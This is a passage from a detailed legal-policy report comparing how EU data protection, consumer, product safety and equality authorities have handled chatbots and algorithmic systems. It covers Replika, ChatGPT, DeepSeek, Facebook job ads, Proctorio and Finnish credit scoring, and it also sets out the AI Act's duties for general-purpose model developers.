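Competitors can also sue if national law allows it. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), a German pharmacist objected that a rival sold medicines through Amazon without getting customers' explicit consent to the use of their health data. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR doesn't prevent a competitor from suing over this under unfair competition law. It also held that the details customers enter when ordering medicines count as health data, even if the medicines need no prescription.

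A provider of AI companion apps could therefore face a GDPR claim from a rival that had paid for proper age checks. But these actions are no easier to win. In May 2025 a consumer organisation from North Rhine-Westphalia asked a Cologne court to stop Meta from training AI on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. The court refused, noting that its preliminary assessment matched the Irish data protection authority's. By then Meta had paused its plans for almost a year at the Irish authority's urging and had added clearer notices, better ways to object and technical safeguards, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

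### Italian cases on AI chatbots

Italy offers the clearest comparison, because its data protection and consumer authorities have both acted against chatbots, in one case against the same service.

| Service and authority | Legal theory | Order | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replika, Garante | No properly identified lawful basis, poor privacy notice, no age checks | Block in February 2023; €5 million fine and order to comply in April 2025 | Appeal pending in May 2025 |
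| ChatGPT, Garante | No identified lawful basis for training, poor privacy notice, no age checks, unreported data breach, no information campaign | Block in March 2023; €15 million fine and a six-month information campaign in November 2024 | Court annulled the 2024 decision without examining the merits |
| DeepSeek, Garante | Failure to show compliance with the GDPR | Limit on processing Italian users' data, January 2025 | Still in place in March 2026 |
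| DeepSeek, AGCM | Inadequate warning about false output | Binding commitments, December 2025 | Case closed with no finding of infringement |

The American company Luka offers Replika as a virtual friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and Luka blocked access there. *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) sets out the conditions on which the Garante agreed to suspend the order in June 2023. Luka had to put an age gate on every registration page, stop rejected children from entering a different birth date, and plan a way for users to report inappropriate answers. Luka promised to lock users out for 24 hours after a failed attempt, and to add software that would ask users to confirm their age again if they described themselves as minors.

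The Garante had to justify the changes it ordered through data protection law, though a product safety regulator might have ordered the same ones. It reasoned, for example, that Luka couldn't rely on a contract with a child as its lawful basis for using the child's data. It raised the chatbot's unsuitable replies to minors and vulnerable people, but it fined Luka in 2025 for the missing lawful basis, problems with its privacy notice and the lack of age checks. In its *AI* press release of May 2025, the Garante said that Luka's newer age checks were still deficient and that it had opened a separate inquiry into how the company trained its model.

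**ChatGPT.** The Garante began looking into ChatGPT after press reports of a bug on 20 March 2023, and ten days later temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It suspended the ban in April after OpenAI agreed to cooperate. The Cross-Border Data Forum credits the ban with getting OpenAI, within weeks, to publish a privacy notice, let people opt out of having their data used for training, and introduce an age check.

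OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary, and on 15 February 2024 the Irish data protection authority confirmed it as OpenAI's EU establishment. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country of a company's main or only EU establishment leads on cross-border cases. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, sent the Irish authority its files on continuing infringements. It kept the files on infringements it considered complete before 15 February and fined OpenAI in November 2024, but the fine did not stand.

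In March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) ruled that the Garante should have transferred the whole case. The GDPR doesn't specify what happens if a company gains an EU establishment during an investigation, so the judge relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). Under that opinion, the lead authority takes over any case that has no final decision yet. The judge also thought it illogical to have to determine the kind of infringement before deciding which authority was competent. Because the question of competence settled the case, the court didn't consider whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR.

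The ruling limits what a national data protection authority can do about a chatbot. The authority can still take urgent provisional measures, as Italy's did in 2023, but if the company has an establishment elsewhere in the EU, the lead authority will normally decide on any fine. A similar limit could apply in Replika's case, because Luka told the Garante in 2023 that its only EU establishment was in the Netherlands.

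The Chinese company DeepSeek had no EU establishment, so the one-stop shop didn't apply. In 2025, after the chatbot was downloaded millions of times within days, the Garante limited the processing of Italian users' data by the two companies behind it (Garante, 2026).

The AGCM opened its own case in April 2025 about "hallucinations", the false or invented statements that language models produce. DeepSeek's chat page carried only a short English notice that AI had generated the answers and that they were "for reference only". The AGCM suspected that this misled consumers. DeepSeek replied that nobody in the industry could eliminate hallucinations and that its users already had enough information. It nevertheless offered commitments, which AGCM (2025) made binding:

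- a permanent notice in Italian below the chat box and on the registration page, telling users always to check the answers
- a further notice inside answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance
- a full Italian translation of the terms of use
- work to reduce hallucinations through better training data, further training and access to up-to-date sources

If DeepSeek breaks these commitments, the AGCM can fine it between €10,000 and €10 million, and can suspend its business for up to 30 days for repeated breaches. The commitments end the suspected deception, but users will still get wrong answers. The AGCM called the technical work to reduce these errors particularly significant, but did not set a target for the reduction or a test to measure it. A market surveillance authority applying an accuracy requirement would have to ask for a target and a test.

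The AGCM's commitments secured better warnings for Italian users of DeepSeek, a service that the Garante had forbidden to process their data. The AGCM's decision didn't mention the ban. DeepSeek had removed its app from Italian stores in January 2025, but the AGCM could still hold test conversations with the chatbot that December. The two measures don't legally conflict, because DeepSeek could obey both by not serving Italy, but an Italian user could reasonably take the new warnings as a sign that the service was now legal.

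A third authority claimed the case. The AGCM had asked AGCOM, the communications regulator, for an opinion, which consumer law requires for practices on the internet. AGCOM refused, arguing that DeepSeek worked like a search engine, so the Digital Services Act applied and AGCOM was the competent authority. The AGCM answered that web search was an optional feature. When asked "Hi, how are you?" in Italian, Google returned results about a song by Dalida, while DeepSeek replied conversationally. The AGCM also noted that a search engine must first be an "intermediary service" under that law, meaning one that transmits or stores other people's information, and that AGCOM hadn't shown that DeepSeek was one. The AGCM had the better argument for ordinary conversation, but a weaker one for when a chatbot searches the web for an answer. The classification will matter under the AI Act too, because the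 AI Office supervises any AI system that is part of a very large search engine.

The consumer case took less than nine months, while the Garante's case against OpenAI took 19 months to reach a decision that a court later annulled. One reason is that an authority that accepts commitments does not have to prove an infringement. Another is that consumer law has no equivalent of the GDPR's one-stop shop. Reuters reported in April 2026 that the AGCM had closed cases against Mistral, a French company, and Scaleup, a Turkish one, on similar terms. Under the GDPR, the Garante would normally have had to leave a case against Mistral to the French authority.

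A warning banner about false output won't settle every complaint, because a chatbot may invent a criminal record for someone who has never used the service or seen the notice. That person can rely on the GDPR's accuracy principle, which the privacy group noyb invoked in a 2024 complaint about ChatGPT in Austria.

### Product law against a privacy harm

Product safety regulators have occasionally acted on privacy directly. In early 2019 Iceland issued an alert through the EU's warning system for dangerous products about the Safe-KID-One, a children's smartwatch from the German company Enox. The watch's app exchanged data with its server without encryption, and the server didn't check who was requesting it. A stranger could look up a child's location history, change the data, track the child or make the watch call any number they chose. The Icelandic authorities classed the risk as serious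 and ordered a recall. Enox objected that the watch had passed tests by a German regulator the year before.

A recall suited this problem because it could remove the watch from every child's wrist, whereas a data protection authority would have had to act against whoever ran the server. But the recall's legal basis was weak. The alert cited the Radio Equipment Directive, whose privacy requirement applied only to equipment types selected by the Commission, which in 2019 had selected none.

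The Commission closed the gap with a regulation adopted in 2021. Since 1 August 2025, it has required safeguards for personal data and privacy in most radio equipment that can connect to the internet, and in connected toys, childcare equipment and wearable devices. Companies that follow the harmonised standards can normally check their own products, but the Commission excluded devices that users can leave without a password, and toys that don't give parents control over access, from the presumption of conformity. The Cyber Resilience Act is due to cover this field from December 2027.

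These rules mainly protect data from outsiders. A smartwatch might meet the standards even if it securely sent a child's location to a manufacturer that then sold it to advertisers. Only the GDPR would deal properly with the sale.

German and French regulators reached different outcomes for a talking doll called My Friend Cayla because they applied different laws. The doll recorded children's questions, sent them over the internet for speech recognition and answered aloud. Anyone within about nine metres could connect to it by Bluetooth and listen or talk to the child. In February 2017 the German network regulator banned the doll as an illegal hidden listening device and told parents to destroy it. That December the French data protection authority publicly gave the doll's Hong Kong-based maker two months to fix the security and inform users properly. The German ban protected children in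 homes that already had the doll, while the French notice would have allowed an improved version to stay on sale.

### Mental health and AI toys

Since December 2024, the EU's General Product Safety Regulation has covered consumer products and risks that more specific safety laws don't. Its recitals use the World Health Organization's definition of health, which includes mental and social well-being, and mention the mental health risks that connected products can pose to children. The regulation requires manufacturers to consider a product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities" when they assess its safety. The AI Act's recitals describe the regulation as a safety net for product-related AI systems that aren't high-risk.

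An authority could therefore order a recall because a product harmed children psychologically, without finding any physical danger or misuse of data. Psychological harm would be harder to prove, because the regulation sets no measure of it and addresses it most clearly in the recitals, which aren't binding. The regulation also defines a product as any "item", so it is debatable whether an app without a device counts. These gaps matter for companion chatbots, where the suspected harm may be emotional dependence.

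There is less doubt that product safety law covers AI toys, because a toy is plainly a product. In November 2025 the American consumer group PIRG reported that Kumma, a teddy bear from the company FoloToy that used an OpenAI model, had told testers where to find knives and matches and had discussed sexual practices. OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access, and FoloToy briefly withdrew its products. Both companies acted before any safety authority did, and OpenAI could stop the toy everywhere at once. But OpenAI was enforcing its own terms of use, which it can change.

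An EU authority dealing with such a bear could already rely on the general rule that toys must not endanger children's health. The EU's new toy safety regulation, which applies from August 2030, explicitly includes mental health in that rule. From August 2028, the AI in a toy could also count as high-risk under the AI Act, but only if the toy needs an outside check before sale.

### EU guidance on the AI Act and the GDPR

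The Commission and the EDPB have been preparing joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR apply together. A Commission official said in March 2026 that the work wouldn't wait for changes to the legislation (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won’t wait for amendments*). *A view from Brussels* (2026), published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reported in June that a draft could come soon and a final version by the end of the year. An EDPB lawyer said the guidelines would cover transparency, among other subjects.

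The end of 2026 was an ambitious date for the AI guidelines. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025), on the Digital Services Act, took just over a year to go from consultation draft to final text in September 2026. The EDPB wrote those alone, whereas the AI guidelines also need the Commission's agreement. The two bodies have already worked together on guidelines about the Digital Markets Act and the GDPR, which the EDPB's *DMA and GDPR* (2025) describes as their first joint guidelines.

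Because the AI guidelines were issued early, parts of them could soon be out of date. Fazlioglu (2026), in *EU AI Act*, expects the EU's two omnibus packages to change both laws further. But waiting would have left companies without official advice for longer, and a consultation draft is easy to correct.

Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems must state that their systems comply with the GDPR. In a December 2024 opinion on AI models, the European Data Protection Board said that data protection authorities may take this statement into account, but that it isn't conclusive. A hospital or employer that buys such a system therefore can't treat the statement as proof that the provider trained the system lawfully.

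The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), still a consultation draft in July, address the charge that OpenAI hadn't identified a lawful basis for training. Under the draft, a private company may rely on its legitimate interests if it needs the personal data and people's rights don't outweigh those interests. The company should also define in advance what it collects, filter out certain kinds of data and exclude websites whose operators clearly object to scraping.

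The Garante faulted Luka, the company behind Replika, for not checking users' ages well enough. In its guidance, the EDPB advises online platforms to avoid age checks that identify users unambiguously, and adds that the Digital Services Act alone doesn't justify storing a user's age permanently. A company can satisfy both authorities by confirming only that a user is over 18 and then deleting the evidence, but it would have to design the check that way from the start.

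The Commission and the EDPB also began work in 2026 on joint guidance about competition law and data protection, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bodies unite to dissect overlap between competition laws, data privacy rules* (2026). That guidance would be the natural place to explain how the consultation procedure from the *Meta* case works, including what counts as a reasonable time to reply. This would also help market surveillance authorities, but the AI Act guidelines would need to confirm that the procedure applies to them.

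## What equality bodies have found in cases about algorithms

Equality bodies have fewer powers over companies than the data protection and consumer authorities that acted against chatbots, and they can rarely inspect how a system works. They usually start with a suspicion that software treats one group worse than another. Equality bodies in two countries examined a complaint about job advertisements on Facebook using largely the same evidence, and their work shows how much they can establish from such a suspicion.

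### Job advertisements on Facebook

Employers can't choose to show a Facebook job ad only to men, because Facebook's owner, Meta, removed that option for job, housing and credit ads. But an algorithm still picks who sees the ad from the audience the employer selects, and the campaign group Global Witness suspected that it was sorting people by sex.

In early 2023 Global Witness advertised real vacancies in France and the Netherlands over two-day periods, according to a CNN article reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Global Witness' *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023) reports that the group limited the audience to adults who lived in the country or had recently been there. It also chose a campaign goal under which Facebook looks for people likely to click through to the advertised website, and left the rest to Facebook's algorithm.

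The first two rows of the table come from the *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026) of the Défenseur des droits, the French equality body. The other two come from MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, an article on the Dutch case. The last column assumes that equal numbers of men and women could have seen each ad.

| Job advertised | Main audience | Share of viewers | How much likelier that sex was to see the ad |
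| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Childcare post | Women | 94% | About 16 times |
| Pilot | Men | 85% | About 6 times |
| Stereotypically male jobs, tested countries | Men | 90.9% | About 10 times |
| Stereotypically female jobs, tested countries | Women | 78.6% | Nearly 4 times |

The last figure may describe a single ad, because HRD's *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm* gives 79% for the pre-school vacancy alone. The test was small and couldn't show why the audiences differed. For example, other advertisers might have been paying more to reach women, which would make any cheap ad reach more men, but that can't explain why the childcare ad went almost entirely to women under the same settings.

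This probably happened because the algorithm had learned who usually clicks on such ads. Global Witness ran a similar test in the United Kingdom in 2021 and complained to the equality and data protection authorities there. According to Global Witness, Facebook answered that its system tried to show people the ads they would find most interesting. That may well be true, but a man who would have applied for the childcare job still did not see the ad.

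In the United States, an employer can justify a skewed audience for a job ad if the skew reflects real differences in qualifications. MIT Technology Review's *Facebook's ad algorithms are still excluding women from seeing jobs* (2021) describes an earlier, more careful experiment that controlled for this. A team including the computer scientist Aleksandra Korolova advertised pairs of jobs that needed the same qualifications but had different workforces, such as delivery drivers for Domino's, who are mostly men, and for Instacart, where more drivers are women. Facebook showed the Domino's ad to a larger share of men. The researchers found no such skew on LinkedIn, which suggests that a platform can deliver job ads without one.

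### How Meta lost the argument over proof

Global Witness and the Dutch women's rights foundation Bureau Clara Wichmann took the results to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. Fondation des Femmes, a French women's rights group, and the association Femmes Ingénieures took the French case to the Défenseur des droits. The groups also asked both countries' data protection authorities to check whether Meta used people's data fairly and lawfully, so four authorities received complaints based on the same tests.

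The Dutch Institute decided first, on 18 February 2025, in Opinion 2025-17. Because Meta wasn't the employer, the Institute applied equality law by treating the display of job ads as a service that Meta provides to Facebook's users. An EU directive on sex equality in services excludes the content of advertising, but the complaint was about who saw the ads, not what was in them.

*The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in*, by the complainants' law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira, summarises the rest of the reasoning. The tests were enough to raise a presumption of indirect discrimination, so Meta had to disprove it. Meta accepted that data on users' sex could feed into the algorithm but, MediaLaws reports, did not refute the claim that this could reinforce stereotypes. The Institute held that Meta had a duty of care to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping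 and neutralise any it found, and that Meta had not shown that it did so.

This shift in the burden of proof decided the case. Global Witness had only a handful of ads and no access to the algorithm, while Meta had the delivery records of every job ad. Meta could have used those records in its defence if they had shown balanced audiences overall. The Institute did not have to establish how the algorithm worked, which it could hardly have done without Meta's help.

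The duty of care is close to the AI Act's duties on bias, so the Institute reached something like a product safety duty through a discrimination complaint.

On 10 October 2025 the Défenseur des droits also found indirect discrimination based on sex, relying on the test results and on research showing that algorithms can automate discrimination. It said the skew harms both sexes, since men miss jobs in childcare and women miss jobs in aviation, but that women may lose more because male-dominated jobs often pay better.

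### What Meta had to do

The press sometimes made the rulings sound stronger than they were. According to the CNN report that KVIA carried, the Dutch Institute said Facebook "must revise" its algorithm, but the Institute's opinions are not binding. The Défenseur des droits recommended that Meta Ireland and Facebook France take the measures needed to make job ads non-discriminatory, and gave them three months to report back.

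A Meta spokesperson responded to the French decision in November 2025 by saying, "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options," according to NDTV's *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*. The three-month deadline passed in January 2026. The French body can then issue an injunction and, if the company ignores that too, publish a special report naming it in France's official gazette. The body's account of the decision in its April 2026 annual report does not name Facebook or mention a reply from the company or an injunction.

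Meta had already built a partial solution in the United States. To settle a Justice Department lawsuit over housing ads, it agreed in 2022 to develop the Variance Reduction System. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) explains that the system compares the people who see an ad with everyone who was eligible to see it. If the audience contains too many men, the system changes the bidding to slow delivery to men or speed up delivery to women.

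Global Witness points out that the settlement covered only housing ads in the United States, though Meta said it would extend the system to job and credit ads there. Albert, in *Don't count on Meta's new AI system to solve discriminatory ads*, found gaps in Meta's compliance report that made it hard to check whether the system worked as intended. Still, the system's existence weakens any argument that the skew in Europe is unavoidable. Balancing audiences by sex would also raise few data protection problems, since sex isn't specially protected data.

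In the United States, the Superior Court of the District of Columbia refused to dismiss the Equal Rights Center's claims that Meta discriminated, both intentionally and unintentionally, in ad delivery, according to Brookings' *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*. The Center argues, much as in the Dutch case, that useful ads are part of what users get in return for using Facebook, so a user who sees worse ads because of her sex gets a worse service. It still has to prove its allegations.

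### Whether a product safety regulator would have found the skew

Annex III of the AI Act expressly lists placing targeted job advertisements as a high-risk use. Meta's system delivers every kind of ad, but it seems hard for Meta to argue on that basis that the system isn't intended for recruitment. Meta puts job ads in a special category with their own rules, so it knows when its system is distributing vacancies.

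The AI Office would be the supervisor because Facebook is a very large online platform. The office could demand the delivery figures for all job ads in the EU, broken down by sex, which would be far better evidence than Global Witness had.

But the Office might find it difficult to say what was wrong. Meta designed the system to reach people who are likely to click, and it probably does that very well. The duty to examine data for bias would reveal the skew but set no limit on it. The two equality bodies' findings would help, because they establish that an unexplained skew of this size can be unlawful. But even after the high-risk duties start, Meta could claim the exemption for older systems.

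The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights holds employers responsible if recruitment software leads them to discriminate, so an employer could face a complaint about who saw its vacancy, even if it didn't choose that audience. In a survey by the Institute, 96% of employers used online platforms to advertise vacancies or look for candidates, and 12% used an algorithm to select applicants, but hardly any checked whether the tools were fair.

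### Exam software that lost a student's face

Robin Pocornie, a Black master's student at VU Amsterdam, took her exams at home during the pandemic while a program called Proctorio monitored her. The program uses face detection to check that the student is still there. It sometimes failed to find her face and removed her from the exam with messages such as "face not found" and "room too dark". The university denied that this was discrimination and suggested that her internet connection was unstable. Proctorio told the university that an external investigation had found nothing wrong with the software.

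Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* (2022) reports that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights gave an interim ruling in her favour in December 2022. The Institute presumed indirect discrimination, and the university had to disprove it. The presumption was supported by outside research from 2021, in which the student researcher Akash Satheesan reported that the face-detection models he traced to Proctorio missed Black faces in more than half of the images he tested.

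But in its final ruling, in October 2023, the Institute found no discrimination. It now accepted that Pocornie's problems could have had other causes, such as her glasses. It also didn't blame the university for failing to check the software beforehand. Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software did not discriminate against VU student after all* (2023) explains that the university had been under pressure because of the pandemic and had relied on what Proctorio told it.

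The university still lost on one point. It took seven months to deal with her complaint, and the Institute found that this delay was itself discriminatory. A product test would not have found that kind of fault. The university's independent newspaper, Ad Valvas, reported the outcome under the headline *VU didn't discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint*. The university apologised and promised to review its complaints procedure.

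The outcome makes legal sense. The equality law case concerned one student at one university, and the evidence about her exams was ambiguous. A program could fail more often for dark-skinned students and still not have caused a particular student's trouble. The ruling therefore leaves open whether Proctorio's software discriminates against other students.

A market surveillance authority would have been better placed to answer that question. Annex III covers systems that monitor students for prohibited behaviour during tests, so exam software like this would be high-risk. The authority could ask the provider for the external investigation that Proctorio mentioned and for detection rates by skin colour, and it could order a new test if those were missing. It wouldn't need to know why a particular exam went wrong. The provider would also find it harder to rely on untrue statements, because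 giving an authority incorrect information is an offence under the Act.

Universities couldn't simply shift responsibility to the provider either. Robbert Dijkgraaf, then the Dutch education minister, told parliament in 2022 that educational institutions are responsible for a learning environment free of discrimination and racism (Dijkgraaf, 2022). In 2023 the Institute excused reliance on a supplier's assurances. It might be less forgiving if the same thing happened today, outside an emergency, because the risk is now well known.

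Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier for Uber Eats, lost access to the app in 2021 after its face recognition software repeatedly failed to match his selfies to his profile picture. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality body, and a drivers' union paid for his claim. An employment tribunal refused Uber's request to throw the claim out, and Uber paid Manjang a settlement in March 2024. The case ended without a finding on whether the software recognised Black couriers less reliably.

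Such a check would be hard to classify even under the AI Act. Annex III excludes biometric systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, but a check that decides whether a courier may keep working could still fall under the employment heading, which covers decisions that end a working relationship.

### The Finnish credit score

In Finland, an equality body and a data protection authority examined the same credit scoring practice. In 2015 a credit company refused a man who wanted to buy building materials online on credit. It hadn't looked at his income, and he had no record of missed payments. Its system scored him using statistics about people of his sex, age, first language and place of residence. Men scored lower than women, and Finnish speakers lower than Swedish speakers, who are a minority in Finland. He would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish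 speaker.

Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman took the case to the country's equality tribunal, which ruled in 2018. The Data Protection Ombudsman dealt with the company's scoring a year later. The last column of the table shows what a market surveillance authority would examine if the AI Act's high-risk rules applied.

| | Equality tribunal, 2018 | Data Protection Ombudsman, 2019 | Market surveillance authority |
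| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main question | Did the company treat the applicant worse because of a protected characteristic? | Did it assess people lawfully and explain the result? | Is the scoring system accurate, documented and tested for bias? |
| Finding | Direct discrimination on several grounds | An upper age limit says nothing about ability to pay; customers got too little information about automated decisions | Depends on whether the system counts as AI |
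| Result | Ban on the practice, with a fine of €100,000 if it continued | Order to change the practice | Possible order to correct the system |

The scoring formula used the protected characteristics openly, so the tribunal didn't need statistics or a presumption of discrimination. Unlike the Dutch and French bodies, it could prohibit the practice and threaten a fine. But it couldn't award the applicant compensation, which he would have had to seek in an ordinary court.

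The two decisions complemented each other because the tribunal dealt with a past refusal, while the data protection order improved the information that later customers would get. The two bodies decided a year apart, and neither needed the other's permission or evidence.

A financial supervisor would be the market surveillance authority here, because credit scoring of people is on the Annex III list. It might not be able to do much, because a fixed table of points that people set from past statistics may not meet the AI Act's definition of an AI system. Even if it did, the system could be reasonably accurate, since members of some groups do miss payments more often on average, though that did not help the man in this case, who paid his bills.

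The AI Act's duty to look for bias would also cover less than the tribunal did, because it refers to discrimination that EU law prohibits. EU directives forbid sex discrimination in services but, unlike Finnish law, they don't forbid age discrimination in lending or discrimination by place of residence. A provider could check its system for every kind of discrimination that EU law prohibits and still miss half of what made the practice unlawful in Finland.

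### Systems that the AI Act barely touches

Equality bodies can also look at software that isn't high-risk. In 2023 the Dutch dating app Breeze asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights about its own algorithm. The company feared that the matching program, which learned from users' past choices, gave people with darker skin or a non-Dutch background a lower chance of a match. The Institute answered that Breeze was allowed, and required, to change the algorithm to prevent discrimination.

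A market surveillance authority would have no reason to look at Breeze, because dating isn't on the Annex III list. The algorithm may have predicted users' choices correctly, in which case it would have passed an accuracy test. The company wanted to know its legal position, and an equality body could give it an answer without opening a formal case. Non-binding opinions are underrated for this purpose, since a company is unlikely to report itself to an authority that can fine it.

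France's data protection authority, the CNIL, told the Défenseur des droits about a French platform for click workers, who do small online tasks such as entering data or moderating content. The Défenseur opened a case on its own initiative and asked a team of academic researchers to analyse the platform's algorithms. In decision 2025-086, it found that the platform discriminated in recruitment by nationality, place of residence and the country of the worker's bank account.

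The researchers also found opaque certification and rating systems that could make workers lose points, and therefore income. The Défenseur saw a risk of indirect discrimination against people in economic hardship, a protected ground in France but not in the EU directives.

A market surveillance authority would have seen only part of this. The ratings could fall under the Act if they used AI, because AI systems that rate workers or allocate tasks based on their behaviour are high-risk. But excluding people because of their nationality or bank account doesn't require AI. The rights body could examine the whole platform, whereas a product regulator would have to separate the AI system from the ordinary rules around it.

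### Who brings the cases and who does the tests

None of these cases began with an authority that routinely checked algorithms. Campaign groups paid for the Facebook tests, and information from the CNIL started the click-work case. The Racism and Technology Center, a Dutch non-profit, advised Pocornie. The Finnish case arose only because a company had openly refused the applicant, whereas people who are never shown a job ad don't know they have anything to complain about.

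The number of complaints also suggests that equality bodies hear about a small part of the problem. The Défenseur des droits received 5,679 complaints about discrimination in 2024, 5.5% of all its complaints, although people in France say they experience more discrimination than before. The institution considers this number low and ran a national survey partly to understand the difference (Défenseur des droits, 2025).

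The Défenseur des droits, the French equality body, reports that it received 165,011 complaints and requests in 2025, 17% more than the year before. It had 262 staff and 650 volunteer delegates. The delegates handle more than three quarters of the complaints, but they can only mediate, so only the staff can investigate an algorithm. More than 50,000 complaints concerned foreign nationals, mostly people who couldn't renew a residence permit, and a faulty government website caused many of these complaints. An ordinary online service can therefore take up far more of an equality body's time than AI does.

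The institution also says that its budget is among the lowest in Europe relative to population, and that it had to save about €500,000 in 2025. It has an interest in saying so, but its output is consistent with these figures. In 2025 it issued 100 decisions with recommendations and opened only eight cases on its own initiative. Even a few technical investigations a year would be a considerable commitment.

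Equality bodies share expertise on algorithms with one another and with other institutions. The Défenseur leads a working group on AI in the Equinet network, which has held seminars and published guides on assessing algorithmic discrimination. The Council of Europe (2025) worked with equality bodies in Belgium, Finland and Portugal on a legal study of the subject. In France, the Défenseur has also joined talks, led by the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise, on how rights bodies and market surveillance authorities will cooperate under the AI Act.

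Better legal tools can make up for some of the shortage. In April 2025 France allowed more associations to bring group actions and improved the compensation available through them. France's highest civil court also confirmed, in a case about trade union members, that the lighter burden of proof applies to group actions over discrimination. An association could now take findings like those against Facebook to court, where a ruling would bind the company.

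### The two equality body directives

The EU adopted two directives in 2024 to strengthen equality bodies. Directive (EU) 2024/1499 covers discrimination by race, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, as well as sex discrimination in social security and services. Directive (EU) 2024/1500 covers sex discrimination at work. The two are otherwise nearly identical, and governments had until 19 June 2026 to put them into national law.

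Apart from the access to information and the role in court described earlier, four of their requirements bear on algorithm cases:

- Equality bodies must be independent and have the human, technical and financial resources they need. The recitals specifically mention the ability to assess automated systems.
- They must be able to open an inquiry when they suspect discrimination, without waiting for a perfect complaint.
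- They must be able to issue opinions or decisions. Each country chooses whether these are binding.
- Governments must set up a way to follow up non-binding opinions, such as a duty for the company to report what it did.

The last requirement would have helped most in the Facebook case. If Dutch law required Meta to respond to the Institute's opinion, the Institute would at least know whether Meta had changed anything. The French three-month deadline already works similarly, but the only sanction for not responding is publicity.

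If an equality body with the right to open inquiries suspected a general problem with the exam software, it could ask several universities for their records instead of judging one student's exams. It would still need the provider's test results, and its strongest route to those is the AI Act.

The directives leave other weaknesses in place. They set no minimum budget or number of staff, so a government can call almost any level of funding adequate. They also add no protected grounds.

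While the directives were still proposals, the Dutch minister told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that they might bring the Institute more cases, but that nobody could yet estimate how many or what they would cost. The government was also considering whether to let the Institute rule on all government action, including social security. This would matter for algorithms because public authorities use them to check benefit claims, and the Institute has limited powers over such decisions.

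The equality bodies decided all the cases described here before the June 2026 deadline, so none of them tests the new rules. According to the Défenseur des droits, governments were still preparing their laws a year before the deadline, and Equinet members who met in Brussels worried about obstacles in their own countries. If a country misses the deadline, its equality body can't yet use the new right to information against a private platform or software provider.

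The Commission is to judge the results using common indicators, which the Défenseur and a few other bodies have tested. Governments' first reports on how the directives work in practice are due in 2031. Equality bodies will need their technical staff as soon as the high-risk rules for hiring software apply, which should be more than three years earlier.

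## Harms from general-purpose models that neither kind of regulator fully reaches

The job advertisements, exam software and credit scores that equality bodies have examined each served one purpose, so an authority could ask how well they served it and who lost out. A large language model can check a tenancy agreement, comfort a lonely teenager and argue about an election. Its developer rarely promises that it will do any of these well, so a product safety regulator has little to test it against. Thousands of businesses build the same model into their services, and each sees only its own users. Rights bodies also struggle, because people may never find out that the model served them badly, or may share no characteristic that equality law protects.

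Five questions help to locate the gaps:

1. Does the model or chatbot fail a purpose that its provider has stated?
2. Is there an identifiable person whom it harmed?
3. Does that person have a right that covers the harm?
4. Is an authority competent to act?
5. Can the person get a remedy?

A product safety regulator can often act without an identifiable victim, and a rights body can often act when a model has no stated purpose. If a harm has no identifiable victim and comes from a model with no stated purpose, there may be no authority with a reason to open a case.

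### What the AI Act requires of model developers

Because general-purpose models have no single purpose, the AI Act regulates the models as well as the systems built on them. Under Article 53, developers must keep technical documentation, tell the companies that build on a model what it can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 54 requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative there. None of these duties concerns how the model treats people.

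Developers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. Article 51 presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and the Commission can add others. Article 52 gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission. Article 55 requires the developer to test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the model against theft.

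A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to do this. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the code's chapter on safety and security and a statement by the independent experts who led the drafting. These experts assumed that the heavier duties would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. A company that follows the chapter writes a framework, tests each model before release and reports to the AI Office. It also sets its own criteria for how much systemic risk is acceptable, so the objection that providers judge their own residual risk applies here too. The code has less legal force than a harmonised standard because it gives no presumption of conformity, as the recitals to the European Union's July amendment confirm.

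To enforce these duties, the Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk and can fine it up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Its powers to inspect models go well beyond those of any rights body. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to demand the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging, so that the company can't see what the inspectors are trying. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. Fundamental rights should count as such an interest, since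 protecting them is one of the Act's aims.

Members of the public can do little to trigger these powers. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office's public complaint tool covers AI systems under its supervision, but only companies that build on models can use the separate channel for complaints about models. Someone who thinks the model behind several chatbots has defamed her can therefore complain about the chatbots, but not formally about the model.

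### Whether "systemic risk" covers harm to rights

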